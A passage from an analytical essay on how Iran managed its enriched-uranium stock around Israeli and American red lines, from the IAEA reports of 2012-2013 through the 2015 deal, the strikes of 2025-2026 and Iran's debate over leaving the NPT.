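The table tracks the gas across six quarterly IAEA reports, including the August 2012 report, which came out before the speech. Each stock figure is either the IAEA's own or the total made minus the amount converted. The last column gives the share of newly made gas that Iran converted since the previous report.

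| IAEA report | Gas made since 2010 (kg) | Converted to oxide (kg) | Gas left (kg) | New gas converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 189 | 71 | 117 | |
| November 2012 | 233 | 83 | 149 | 26 percent |
| February 2013 | 280 | 111 | 167 | 60 percent |
| May 2013 | 324 | 141 | 182 | 68 percent |
| August 2013 | 373 | 185 | 186 | 91 percent |
| November 2013 | 410 | 213 | 196 | 73 percent |

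Iran kept its stock of gas below 200 kilograms throughout by converting some of it. Without conversion, the stock would have entered the range of 220 to 250 kilograms by November 2012 and exceeded it by February 2013. Between the reports of May and November 2013, Iran made 86 kilograms of gas but let its stock grow by only 14.

Reports at the time overstated how much the stock grew over the winter. In 2012 the IAEA counted gas as sent for conversion once Iran had attached its cylinder to the conversion line, and on that basis the stock was 91 kilograms in August and 135 in November. From February 2013 it counted gas in attached cylinders as still in stock (IAEA 2013). The Arms Control Association's *A First Look at the February 2013 IAEA Report on Iran* (2013) therefore gave an increase of 32 kilograms since November. With the same counting method for both dates, the increase was less than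 20 kilograms.

Whether Iran stayed below one bomb's worth depends partly on the definition. The IAEA's report of November 2013 put the stock at about 196 kilograms of gas, which contains about 26 kilograms of U-235. That is slightly more than the 25 kilograms that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. But further enrichment would have lost some of the U-235 in the waste, so practical estimates of the gas needed start at 220 kilograms. Iran was roughly 10 to 20 percent below the line that Israeli officials and most analysts had in mind.

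Iran was also getting closer to a bomb in ways that the line did not cover. Between November 2012 and May 2013, the number of older centrifuges at Natanz rose from 10,414 to 13,555. According to the IAEA's May 2013 report, Iran had installed 689 machines or empty casings of a more powerful type there. The Bipartisan Policy Center estimated Iran's breakout time at 60 to 180 days in November 2011 and at 28 to 103 days a year later.

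### Why Iran held back

Iran said it was converting its 20 percent uranium to make fuel, and this was partly true. Conversion began on 17 December 2011, nine months before Netanyahu's speech, so the speech can't have caused it. By May 2013 Iran had made 16 fuel assemblies for the Tehran reactor and delivered six. But the reactor was small, and Iran was making more 20 percent uranium than it could soon use. In April 2013 an Iranian official said the material was also for four other reactors under construction. A week later Iran told the IAEA it was still choosing sites for them. Fuel needs explain why Iran had a conversion plant, but not why it used the plant more as its stock approached the line.

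Sanctions were seriously damaging Iran's economy. The European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in July 2012, and Netanyahu acknowledged the damage in his speech. But Iran went on making about 15 kilograms of 20 percent uranium a month, which it would have slowed if sanctions had been enough to restrain the programme. Sanctions gave Iran a reason to seek a deal but not to keep its stock below one particular amount.

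The prospect of talks seems a better explanation. When the November 2012 report came out, 10 days after Obama's re-election, Business Recorder (2012) suggested that Iran might be converting the gas partly to ease Western suspicion. Negotiations with six world powers resumed in February 2013, American and Iranian officials met secretly in Oman, and in June Iranians elected Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to improve relations with the West. A government about to bargain would have reason to add centrifuges that it could trade away, and to limit its stock so that it didn't provoke an attack before reaching a deal.

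The main evidence that Iran feared a strike is in the last column of the table. The share of gas that Iran converted rose from about a quarter to nine-tenths as the stock grew, as we would expect from a state keeping a safety margin. Iran converted no 20 percent gas between 27 September 2012, the day of the speech, and 10 November, which is evidence against a direct reaction to the speech. But the stock was still far below the line, so Iran had no need to hurry.

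Fear of a strike and hope for a deal are hard to separate, because an attack would have ended the talks. Together they explain the pattern better than fuel or sanctions do. The evidence would be stronger if Netanyahu's limit had come as a surprise, but analysts had been discussing a bomb's worth of 20 percent uranium for months, and Israel had been threatening to attack since at least 2011. Iran's leaders did not admit to obeying an Israeli limit, but they would have had good reason to hide it if they were. The dispute over these figures gives some support to Lebovic's objection to technical lines, because either fear of a strike or preparation for a deal could explain a stock of 180 kilograms.

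### Fordow and the closing window

Israel was also watching where Iran enriched its uranium. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran had secretly built a second enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant only days before. It then gave the agency four successive accounts of the design, each stating a different purpose.

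The plant lay under some 80 metres of rock. The United States had a bomb of nearly 14 tonnes that might reach it and aircraft to carry it, but Israel had neither. Ehud Barak, then Israel's defence minister, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity", in which an Israeli attack could no longer do enough damage. Netanyahu told the UN that the question was not when Iran would get the bomb but at what stage nobody could stop it. UN News' *At UN General Debate, Israeli leader calls for 'red line'* (2012) noted that he tied his timetable to how vulnerable the targets were.

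An enforcer may attack a programme it would otherwise tolerate if it expects to lose the ability to strike later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Israel would lose 100 points if Iran got a bomb and 20 points by striking, that a strike works four times in five, and that Israel thinks there is a chance p that Iran will go for a bomb. If Israel strikes now, it loses 20 + 20p on average, because the strike sometimes fails. If it can still strike later, it can wait and strike only if Iran goes for a bomb, losing 40p on average. Waiting is then better unless Israel is certain that Iran will go for a bomb. If Fordow would make a later strike useless, Israel loses 100p on average by waiting, so striking now is better if p is above 25 percent.

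Moving centrifuges underground would not raise Iran's enrichment level or produce extra material, but it could deny Israel another chance to strike. A state that watched only its stock of uranium could therefore make itself a target by moving its centrifuges. The start date of the Osirak reactor had similarly limited Israel's chance to strike.

Iran finished installing 2,784 centrifuges at Fordow between August and November 2012 but ran only 696 of them, a quarter. Four more groups were ready to start in November, but Iran was still running the same 696 in May 2013. They made most of its new uranium enriched to 20 percent. Iran may have left the others idle to signal restraint or to save them for the negotiations. In Barak's terms, leaving them idle made little difference, because Iran could have switched them on after it was too late for Israel to attack.

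Israel did not attack. Several of its serving and former security chiefs opposed a strike, and Obama had said he would use force if necessary to stop Iran from getting a weapon. Because the United States had heavier bombs, it would still be able to strike after Israel no longer could, so Israel could let its own chance pass if it trusted the Americans. The Forward read Netanyahu's speech as a step back from an imminent attack because it moved the danger to the following year.

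### The limits of the 2015 deal

In November 2013 Iran and the six powers reached an interim agreement, which took effect on 20 January 2014. Iran stopped enriching above 5 percent and agreed to dilute half of its 20 percent gas and convert the rest. The stock of 20 percent gas had fallen to 160.6 kilograms by the next quarterly report (IAEA 2014), and none was left by summer 2014.

The final deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015, limited every part of the fuel programme in exchange for sanctions relief.

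| | Before the talks | Under the deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment level | 20 percent | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched gas | Several tonnes | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching at Natanz | About 9,000, with thousands more idle | 5,060, all of the oldest type | 10 years |
| Fordow | 2,710 installed, some enriching | 1,044 installed, no enrichment | 15 years |
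| Arak reactor | Under construction | New core that makes little plutonium | Permanent change of design |

The negotiators chose these limits to give a breakout time of at least a year. By a rough calculation, making one bomb's worth of weapons-grade material from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units, if the waste contains 0.3 percent U-235. A stock of 300 kilograms at 3.67 percent already accounts for about 900 of those units, leaving 4,500. An old Iranian centrifuge does about 0.9 units a year, so 5,060 of them could do the remaining work in about a year. If the stock had been allowed to grow to several tonnes, the same centrifuges could have finished the enrichment in a few months. Before the interim agreement, American officials had put Iran's breakout time at two to three months.

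Iran did not stay close to every limit. Its limit of 300 kilograms of enriched uranium gas was equivalent to 202.8 kilograms of uranium. Iran had about 102 kilograms in February 2017 and 174 in May 2019, shortly before it abandoned the limit. Its stock of heavy water, by contrast, was usually close to the agreed 130 tonnes and briefly exceeded it twice in 2016. Iran may have treated the two limits differently because it was selling heavy water abroad and wanted to keep the plant running, whereas exceeding the uranium limit risked the whole deal.

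Netanyahu opposed the deal, although it went much further than his 2012 line by removing the 20 percent stock. He objected that it left Iran with an enrichment industry and that its main limits would expire. His line therefore marked only what he would tolerate for the time being. Iran could have obeyed it and still faced an enforcer who wanted the enrichment plants gone.

### Step by step to 60 percent

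President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the limits. Iran kept to the limits for another year. In May 2019 it announced that it would drop its commitments in stages, 60 days apart, unless the other members helped it sell its oil.

| Date | What Iran did | What had happened shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Passed 300 kg of gas; enriched to 4.5 percent | The United States ended its last exemptions for buyers of Iranian oil |
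| November 2019 | Restarted enrichment at Fordow | Another 60-day deadline had passed |
| January 2020 | Renounced the limit on centrifuges | An American drone killed General Qassem Soleimani |
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20 percent at Fordow | Assassins killed Fakhrizadeh; parliament passed a law requiring the step |
| February 2021 | Ended the deal's extra inspections | The same law set a deadline |
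| April 2021 | Enriched to 60 percent at Natanz | Sabotage cut the power at Natanz |
| November 2022 | Enriched to 60 percent at Fordow | The IAEA's board censured Iran |

The order of events suggests that Iran was retaliating and bargaining more than following a plan to reach a certain level. It announced most of the steps in advance, which it probably would not have done if it had been rushing for a bomb. It also kept to some limits. The IAEA (2020) reported that in October Iran had 128 tonnes of heavy water, two below the limit, and was not reprocessing spent fuel, although it had more than ten times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed.

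The later steps were harder to reverse. Iran began enriching uranium to 20 percent at Fordow on 4 January 2021 (IAEA 2021). In February it gave notice that it would stop applying the additional agreement on inspections and end the monitoring of centrifuge parts (IAEA 2021). Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants, but they could no longer be sure how many centrifuges Iran was making or where it kept them. That made it easier to suspect Iran of having a secret plant, and in Debs and Monteiro's account such suspicion is a reason for an enforcer to strike.

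Early in 2022, Iran passed the limit Netanyahu had set in 2012. In February it had 182 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 percent, equal to about 270 kilograms of gas, and 33 kilograms enriched to 60 percent. By May its 60 percent stock had reached 43 kilograms, about the amount the IAEA considers enough for one bomb after further enrichment. Israel sabotaged Iranian facilities in these years but did not bomb them, and it no longer treated the 2012 limit as a reason for war.

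In January 2023 inspectors found that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges at Fordow without telling them. Samples taken there contained particles enriched to 83.7 percent, close to weapons grade. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations in the process, and by May the IAEA had no further questions. Inspectors had also found particles above the declared 20 percent at Fordow in 2012, and had judged Iran's explanation "not inconsistent" with their own assessment. A few particles don't amount to a stock, and they can't show whether someone was experimenting. But an enforcer with a 90 percent limit now had to consider how quickly Iran could reach it. In February Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran could make a bomb's worth of material in about 12 days, compared with about a year in 2018.

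Iran may have been testing where the line lay, although in the model climbing slowly is no safer than jumping. Each further point still risks everything the state has built, and the best level stays the same if the state climbs one point at a time and has not yet been attacked. Testing helps only if the enforcer gives warnings before it destroys the programme. Iran was getting such warnings, in the form of sabotage, assassinations, sanctions and censures. These did real harm, but they did not end the programme, and after each one Iran could still take another step.

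Some of Iran's conduct in 2023 again looks like adjustment. According to press reports that spring, Israel had warned Western governments that enrichment above 60 percent could bring a military strike. Iran stayed at 60 percent, and from June it cut production at that level from about 9 kilograms a month to 3 while it negotiated with the United States over prisoners and frozen money. But its stock of 60 percent uranium continued to grow and reached 128 kilograms by late October, enough for three bombs after further enrichment. Iran had similarly obeyed the limit Netanyahu set on its stock of enriched uranium in 2012 while adding centrifuges.

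## Iran from threshold state to target, October 2023 to November 2026

When Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Iran could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks. Over the next fifteen months it came into conflict with Israel and the United States, both nuclear-armed and stronger in conventional forces. If latency protects a state, it should have protected Iran then. In *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst now at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, divides this period into two phases. Until about April 2024, Iran's leaders mostly treated their nuclear programme as an asset. After that, they worried more and more about protecting it.

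Iran relied on three defences: the militias it armed across the region, of which Hezbollah in Lebanon was the strongest; a large arsenal of missiles and drones; and the option of building a bomb. The militias and missiles were meant to deter an attack on the nuclear sites through the threat of retaliation, while the option of building a bomb was meant to make enemies careful about pressing Iran on anything else. If the militias and missiles failed, Iran would need that option more, but it would also be easier to attack.

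### Latency on display

Iran got its clearest benefit at the IAEA's quarterly board meetings. Britain, France and Germany favoured censuring Iran in November 2023 and again in March 2024, but Washington talked them out of it both times. According to Western diplomats, Washington feared that Iran would respond by expanding its nuclear programme and escalating in the region. As soon as the November meeting ended without a censure, Iran went back to producing uranium enriched to 60 percent at the faster rate it had given up in June. It also reconnected its centrifuges in the configuration that had probably produced the particles enriched to nearly 84 percent that inspectors found in January 2023.

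The United States was also slow to punish the militias. Iran-backed groups attacked American forces more than 170 times between October and early February, and Washington waited through 19 attacks before it first responded. After a militia killed three American soldiers on 28 January, the United States hit 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Iran made its allies there stop. Brewer thinks the early restraint came partly from fear that Iran would expand its nuclear programme. But the Biden administration already wanted to avoid a fight, to keep the war in Gaza from spreading, so the episode is a fairly weak test of whether nuclear latency deters retaliation.

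Iranian officials drew a more favourable conclusion. In January 2024 a television interviewer asked Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, whether it was time to produce nuclear weapons. He replied that they had no place in Iran's defence doctrine, and that the reason was not a lack of capability. "I think we have achieved such deterrence," he said. Salehi made his remark about the gearbox and the engine the next month.

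Even in this phase, Iran diluted some of its 60 percent uranium between January and March, reducing that stock for the first time. Western officials had privately warned it about the size of the stock, and the March board meeting was approaching. The reduction was too small to affect breakout time, and the stock soon grew again. Still, it resembles the conversions of 2013, when Iran also seems to have stepped back from a limit set by others.

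### From hints to threats

On 1 April 2024 Israel bombed Iran's consulate in Syria and killed seven officials of the Revolutionary Guards, the force that runs Iran's missiles and militia network. Iran answered on 13 April with more than 300 missiles and drones, its first direct attack on Israel. It closed its nuclear sites to inspectors for a day, evidently because it expected retaliation.

Officials then began to threaten openly what they had only hinted at. The Guards officer responsible for defending the nuclear sites warned that Iran would rethink its nuclear doctrine if Israel attacked them. In May Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, said that Iran had not decided to build a bomb, but that if its existence were in danger "there will be no choice but to change our military doctrine". Officials had long cited Khamenei's fatwa, or religious ruling, against nuclear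 weapons as proof that Iran did not want them. Now they suggested that Israel could make Iran abandon it. Fuhrmann calls this kind of threat deterrence by proliferation.

For a few weeks the threats seemed to work. Israel's retaliation on 19 April was much smaller than it had promised, though it destroyed air-defence equipment that protected a nuclear site. Grossi visited Iran in May and thought officials seemed pleased that others were taking them seriously as a nuclear and missile power.

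But Iran's threats were imprecise, a fault that Altman and Miller also found in enforcers' red lines. One former official said that an attack on Iranian soil would be enough to change the doctrine. Others spoke only of a threat to the Islamic Republic's existence, while the Guards officer included mere threats against nuclear facilities. By early 2025 Israel had crossed nearly all of these lines except the one about the Islamic Republic's existence. Iran had still not decided to build a bomb, so an enemy could reasonably conclude that Iran was bluffing.

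### The militias and missiles fail

Iran's other two defences collapsed within about six months. On 30 July 2024 Israel killed Hezbollah's top military commander and, the same day, killed the Hamas leader Ismail Haniyeh in Tehran with a hidden bomb. In September it blew up pagers and radios that it had supplied to Hezbollah through a front company. It then killed the group's leadership, including Hassan Nasrallah, and destroyed about two-thirds of its rockets and missiles. Iran did not intervene to save Hezbollah, its most capable ally.

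Iran's missiles also performed poorly. In April many failed to launch, and Israel, the United States and Arab partners shot down most of the rest. On 1 October Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles with less warning. More got through, but they were too inaccurate to do much damage. Israel replied on 26 October by destroying Iran's most capable air defences, its S-300s, and twelve machines for mixing missile fuel. It also struck a building that Iran used for explosives tests during its old weapons programme. Afterwards one American official described Iran as "essentially naked". In December the government of Bashar al-Assad, Iran's only allied state in the region, fell.

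Iran then talked less about building a bomb, although it had more reason than before to fear an attack on its nuclear sites. In October, 39 members of parliament called for a change of defence doctrine, but when Eslami was asked about leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, he stressed how many steps that would take. The new president, Masoud Pezeshkian, pursued talks with the Europeans. Brewer infers that the leadership had decided that threats invited attack. Threats also forced Iran to either carry them out or back down.

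### Quiet work on the weapon

Iran moved closer to a bomb while its officials spoke more softly. From about March 2024, American and Israeli intelligence saw Iranian scientists doing computer modelling, explosives work and metallurgical research that could be useful for a weapon. American officials did not regard this as a decision to build one, but by July their intelligence agencies had stopped stating in their reports that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. In late 2024 or early 2025, Iran reportedly began exploring ways to build a crude device, presumably because that would be quicker.

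Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium also grew much faster. It rose from 128 kilograms in October 2023 to about 182 a year later and about 409 in mid-May 2025, according to the IAEA's quarterly reports. After October 2024 it grew by about 34 kilograms a month, compared with 9 a month in early 2023. Iran had to assume that its enemies would see this, since inspectors were reporting it to them.

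In Debs and Monteiro's terms, Iran had the disadvantages of secrecy without its benefits. Iran did not admit to its weapons research, so it could not use it to deter anyone or bargain over it. But its enemies knew about the research and had good reason to suspect there was more. Iran's promises to stop at the threshold became harder to believe, as Volpe's argument would predict. In January 2025 American intelligence judged that Khamenei was under growing pressure to restart the weapons programme he had halted in 2003.

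### The strikes of June 2025

Israel had considered attacking the enrichment plants in October 2024 but spared them. Brewer attributes this mainly to pressure from Washington to leave the nuclear and oil sites alone. Israel was probably more willing than the Americans to risk Iran rushing to build a bomb, but it did not want to endanger American military aid. President Trump, who returned to office in January 2025, saw force as an addition to diplomacy and was willing to let Israel attack.

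His administration also changed how much Iranian enrichment it would accept. When talks with Iran began in April, his envoy Steve Witkoff suggested that Iran might keep enriching up to 3.67 percent, the ceiling in the 2015 deal. A day later he said Iran had to eliminate its enrichment programme. On 2 June Trump wrote that an agreement would allow no enrichment, although press reports said the written American offer permitted some at a low level for a limited time. Khamenei rejected the demand to end enrichment.

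On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, its first such finding in almost twenty years. Iran told the agency the same day about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day and the visit never happened. Israeli aircraft hit nuclear sites, air defences and missile forces until 24 June, and killed scientists and much of Iran's senior military command. The United States joined on 22 June, bombing the underground plants at Fordow and Natanz and attacking the tunnels at Isfahan.

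The bombing did not follow a finding that Iran had decided to build a weapon. In March Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had told Congress that Iran was not building one and that Khamenei had not reauthorised the programme. Trump said publicly that he did not care what she had said. Tehran Times' *Bombs that pushed Iran across the rubicon* reports that on 19 June, during the bombing, Grossi said inspectors had found no sign of an active, systematic plan to make a bomb. The newspaper is close to the Iranian establishment and chooses its evidence accordingly, but Gabbard and Grossi both made these statements in public.

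Israel justified the attack by Iran's advancing capability, citing its weapons research, growing uranium stock and plans to mass-produce ballistic missiles. Netanyahu defended the attack with a loose timetable for an Iranian bomb: "It could be a year. It could be within a few months". He was describing a state that might soon be able to build a bomb, which had been his red line since 2012.

### From the ceasefire to the second war

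The attack destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. According to Brewer, it did not destroy the uranium enriched to 60 percent, which lay in tunnels too deep for American bombs to reach. Trump has repeatedly said that the uranium was destroyed, according to Mehr News' *IAEA issues new report on Iran's nuclear program* (2026). Nobody outside Iran has been able to check whether it was.

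Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA on 2 July 2025. In September Grossi and Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, agreed in Cairo on a procedure for restarting inspections, and inspectors returned to some undamaged sites. Later that month the European powers restored the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted, and Iran stopped applying the Cairo agreement. On 20 November the IAEA's board asked for a full account of the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

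In February 2026 American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva with Grossi present as a technical adviser. The IAEA had meanwhile seen satellite images of regular vehicle traffic around the entrances to the Isfahan tunnels. It asked to visit, and Iran refused. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a larger scale. The first day's strikes killed Khamenei in his office, as well as Shamkhani, the former defence minister.

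This time the aims went well beyond nuclear sites. Brewer describes a campaign to topple the Iranian government and destroy its conventional forces, and attributes it to Iran's evident weakness, the mass protests of early 2026 and fears that Iran was rebuilding its military. Trump has repeatedly said the purpose was to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. The attackers did hit several nuclear sites, and a strike on 29 March severely damaged the heavy-water plant at Khondab, near Arak. But according to the Tehran Times, a leaked American assessment, reported elsewhere in March, found no effort to rebuild enrichment. Grossi said that month that inspectors had no evidence of a structured weapons programme, but this was less reassuring than in 2025 because they had been shut out of the bombed sites for nine months.

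The war did not end in a settlement. AP's *US launches new strikes on Iran, which fires back at Gulf states* (2026) reported that in June the United States bombed Iran again over stalled negotiations, and that Iran fired at Bahrain, Kuwait and Jordan. On 17 June Trump and Pezeshkian signed a memorandum under which a final deal would settle what happened to the enriched uranium, including by diluting it in Iran under IAEA supervision. Three weeks later Trump declared the memorandum over.

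In early November Trump told CNN that new American attacks were "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress in quiet talks (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). By 1 December he was saying he no longer needed an agreement because the American naval blockade of Iran was enough (CBS News, *Live Updates*). Iran was keeping the Strait of Hormuz closed to ships that sailed without its permission. On 4 December Trump said that renewed Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government (CBS News).

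### What inspectors no longer know

Inspectors visited Iran's nuclear sites almost every day before June 2025, but they have not returned to any of the bombed ones. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of the IAEA's report of 13 November 2026, records repeated refusals of access, including at a research reactor and a laboratory in Tehran. The only inspections in the quarter it covers were at the undamaged Bushehr power station, which matters least for building a bomb.

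| | Last known position | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60 percent | 440.9 kg in June 2025 | Not verified since |
| Low-enriched uranium | About 8,600 kg | Location not verified |
| Natanz and Fordow | Enriching uranium until June 2025 | Destroyed or badly damaged; no inspections |
| Isfahan enrichment plant | Declared on 12 June 2025 | Never inspected; location and contents unknown |
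| Bushehr power station | Operating under inspection | Still inspected |

Grossi has estimated that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent would be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further and made the weapons, according to AP's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. In March 2026 he said the IAEA believed that a large part of it was in the Isfahan tunnels, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026), which also gives the figure for low-enriched uranium. Diplomats think the enrichment plant that Iran did not declare until June may be in the same tunnels, though a senior diplomat told Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) that nobody knew where it was. If the plant is there, Iran has it and feed material for it in one deep place that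 American bombs did not reach, though nobody has shown that the plant contains any centrifuges.

In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for breaking its safeguards obligations, the first referral of Iran in twenty years. The agency says it can no longer conclude that Iran has kept its declared material in peaceful use. This statement is about what inspectors can check and is not a finding that Iran has diverted any material. At the November board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

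Iran says normal inspections are impossible while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear facilities. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that Iran also complained to the agency about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and asked that inspection data stay confidential. The complaint is convenient for a government with something to hide, but it is not absurd, because a precise account of where the uranium is could also be used to choose targets. Uncertainty may protect Iran for now, much as in Fuhrmann's deterrence by doubt, but it gives an enforcer that fears a hidden programme another reason to strike.

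### The argument over leaving the treaty

Khamenei, who issued the fatwa, is dead, and his son and successor, Mojtaba Khamenei, has not said clearly whether it still holds. Araghchi said in March 2026 that he expected no significant change in policy, but that such rulings depend on the jurist who issues them. Pezeshkian has said that Iran still follows the fatwa.

Calling for nuclear weapons is no longer taboo outside the government. In September 2025 more than seventy members of parliament said Iran needed a nuclear arsenal for deterrence and asked for a new interpretation of the fatwa. A year later one member called for nuclear tests as soon as possible, and 32 former officials demanded immediate withdrawal from the NPT. On 20 September 2026 legislators submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's governing board, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit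 bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). By October there were ten such proposals, according to UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*.

These bills can't take Iran out of the treaty unless the leadership agrees. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security commission, said legislators were ready to act quickly once there was a "state-level decision", according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. In late October Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, publicly asked why Iran should remain a member after the attacks, but said the leadership had not decided anything. Threatening to leave may be a form of bargaining. Actually leaving would also be risky for Iran, since the three months' notice would give its enemies time to act.

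### Why the threshold did not protect Iran

Brewer concludes that latency brought Iran more danger than safety. Its programme was advanced enough to worry its enemies and vulnerable enough to tempt them to strike. Each step Iran took towards a bomb as a deterrent gave them another reason to attack. This also counts against Fuhrmann's conditions for success, though Brewer allows that Iran's weapons research had made it hard for others to tell whether it was hedging or building a bomb.

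A narrower possible explanation is that Iran had become conventionally weak, and that its latency might have been tolerable if Hezbollah and Iran's missiles had still been a threat. In the earlier example, an enforcer with a line of 60 held back until the programme reached 80, because a war would do it 20 points of harm. If that harm falls to 5, the trigger point falls to 65, and a state that has stayed at 70 becomes a target. Iran's expected retaliation did become much smaller in the autumn of 2024, but Iran wasn't standing still, and it enriched faster after its defences had failed.

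| | Nuclear programme | Iran's other defences | Washington | Attacks on nuclear sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Advanced, with open threats to build a bomb | Largely intact | Urged restraint | Air defences near one site |
| October 2024 | More advanced, with hidden weapons research | Hezbollah broken | Opposed strikes on nuclear sites | A former explosives-testing building |
| June 2025 | Over twice as much 60 percent uranium | Air defences and missile production badly damaged | Allowed the attack, then joined | The enrichment plants |
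| February 2026 | Plants wrecked, uranium unverified | Weaker still | Attacked with Israel | Several sites, in a wider war |

The comparison suggests that the collapse of Iran's shield was not enough by itself to prompt an attack on its enrichment plants. In October 2024 Hezbollah was already badly weakened and the nuclear programme was advanced, yet Israel left the plants alone. The clearest change by June 2025 was American consent to an attack. Iran's uranium stock and its reported interest in a crude device had also changed, so the table can't show that consent was decisive, but the timing is hard to explain without it.

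On a third view, no level of enrichment above zero was safe for Iran any longer, because the enforcer had moved its line to a ban on all enrichment. Such a ban also makes complying worse for a state that already has a large programme. In the model, a state with a programme at 60 loses everything if it complies with an order to go to 0. Suppose a finished weapon is worth 100 and a strike does 40 of damage beyond the loss of the programme. Building the weapon then beats complying as long as the chance of a strike is below about 71 percent, compared with 29 percent when stopping at 60 was safe. A demand for zero therefore makes a dash for a weapon more attractive, unless the enforcer can make a strike nearly certain or compensates the state for complying.

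It is less clear that zero enrichment was the American trigger point. It was a negotiating demand, the written offer was apparently softer, and governments often open with more than they will accept. The timing does fit a zero-enrichment trigger, because Trump had given Iran about two months to reach a deal and Israel attacked just after they ran out. Netanyahu had wanted the plants gone since at least 2015 without attacking them, but in 2025 the United States stopped defending the limited enrichment it had tolerated for a decade.

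Many in Tehran now say that Iran's mistake was to stop short of building a bomb. Shamkhani said so in October 2025, and Nezamoddin Mousavi, a former legislator close to the Guards, told an Iranian news site in 2026 that ambiguity had not prevented war. Their best evidence is North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb and has not been attacked since. Trump strengthened their case in September 2026 when he told a rally that if Iran had nuclear weapons he would have treated its leader with respect instead of bombing him.

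The weak point in this argument is that Iran could have been attacked before it finished a weapon. Shamkhani was talking about the 1990s, when Iran's programme was small and secret and it might have had more time. By 2024 Iran could make the fuel for a bomb in weeks but still needed months to build the weapon, and foreign intelligence noticed its modelling work early. Brewer suspects that Israel attacked partly because it was confident it could detect and stop a dash for a bomb. North Korea could deter an attack while it built its weapons because Seoul was in range of its guns. Iran relied on Hezbollah for similar protection.

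Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian nuclear negotiator, argues in *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم/ خطر جنگ دوباره جدی است*, a Persian version of an article for the journal *Middle East Policy*, that Iran should not fall into the trap of building a bomb. He concedes that openness did not protect the country. In 2024 Iran received 493 of the 682 inspections that the IAEA carried out in countries without an Additional Protocol in force, and its enemies bombed it the next year.

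But he distinguishes between nuclear technology, a usable weapon and a credible deterrent. A deterrent has to survive a first attack and then hit back, which takes protected command systems and reliable delivery. Iran's programme is full of foreign spies, its missiles can't reach the United States, and a decision to build would invite strikes before a deterrent was ready. That decision would also lose Iran the legal and diplomatic standing it has as a member of the treaty. In the model's terms, a first bomb is well short of 100, and the enforcer can still strike a state that has one.

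His argument seems right about the next few years, when Iran would have to build under blockade and surveillance. It is less convincing as a general claim. Nobody has attacked North Korea to remove its small arsenal, even though North Korea lacks parity with Washington. An enemy might hesitate to attack a state with even a crude weapon if it could not be sure of destroying that weapon first.

### Evidence that would separate these views

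The 2026 war is the closest there is to a test of the claim that latency itself invites attack, though it is a poor one. Iran had no known working enrichment plant, so its latency was the lowest in years, yet it suffered a larger attack than before. That suggests that Iran's weakness, or hostility to its government, mattered more in 2026 than the level of its programme. But Iran still had its uranium and had stopped letting anyone count it, so an enforcer worried about a secret plant might have judged the programme more advanced than outsiders did.

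Israeli records would help explain why Israel attacked in 2025. Netanyahu has said that he ordered preparations in November 2024, soon after Nasrallah's death. If the planning papers show that officials mainly wanted to use the opening created by Hezbollah's defeat, Iran's conventional weakness explains more. If officials were mainly worried about Iran's weapons research, Brewer's account of a programme that frightened its enemies into acting explains more. The date of the order alone can't settle the question, since Israel had known about the research since that spring.

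Historians would need the American negotiating instructions of 2025 and 2026 to find out whether a safe level existed. If the instructions allowed enrichment at 3.67 percent with inspections, Iran could still have stopped at a safe level. If they allowed no enrichment, or if other evidence showed that Washington would have attacked whatever Iran conceded, it could not have. The failed memorandum of June 2026 is weak evidence that a safe level existed, because both presidents signed a text that would have let Iran dilute its uranium at home instead of handing it over.

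Shamkhani's case depends on how much foreign intelligence missed. If Iran's archives show weapons work that went undetected for years, a secret dash could have succeeded. If Israel and the United States knew most of what Iranian scientists were doing, as the killing of those scientists suggests, a dash would probably have brought the strikes forward. A strike during the dash would support Mousavian's warning about trying to build a bomb, but only a state that finished one under such surveillance could test his further claim that a few weapons would not keep Iran safe.

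## Whether states in general stop just below the line

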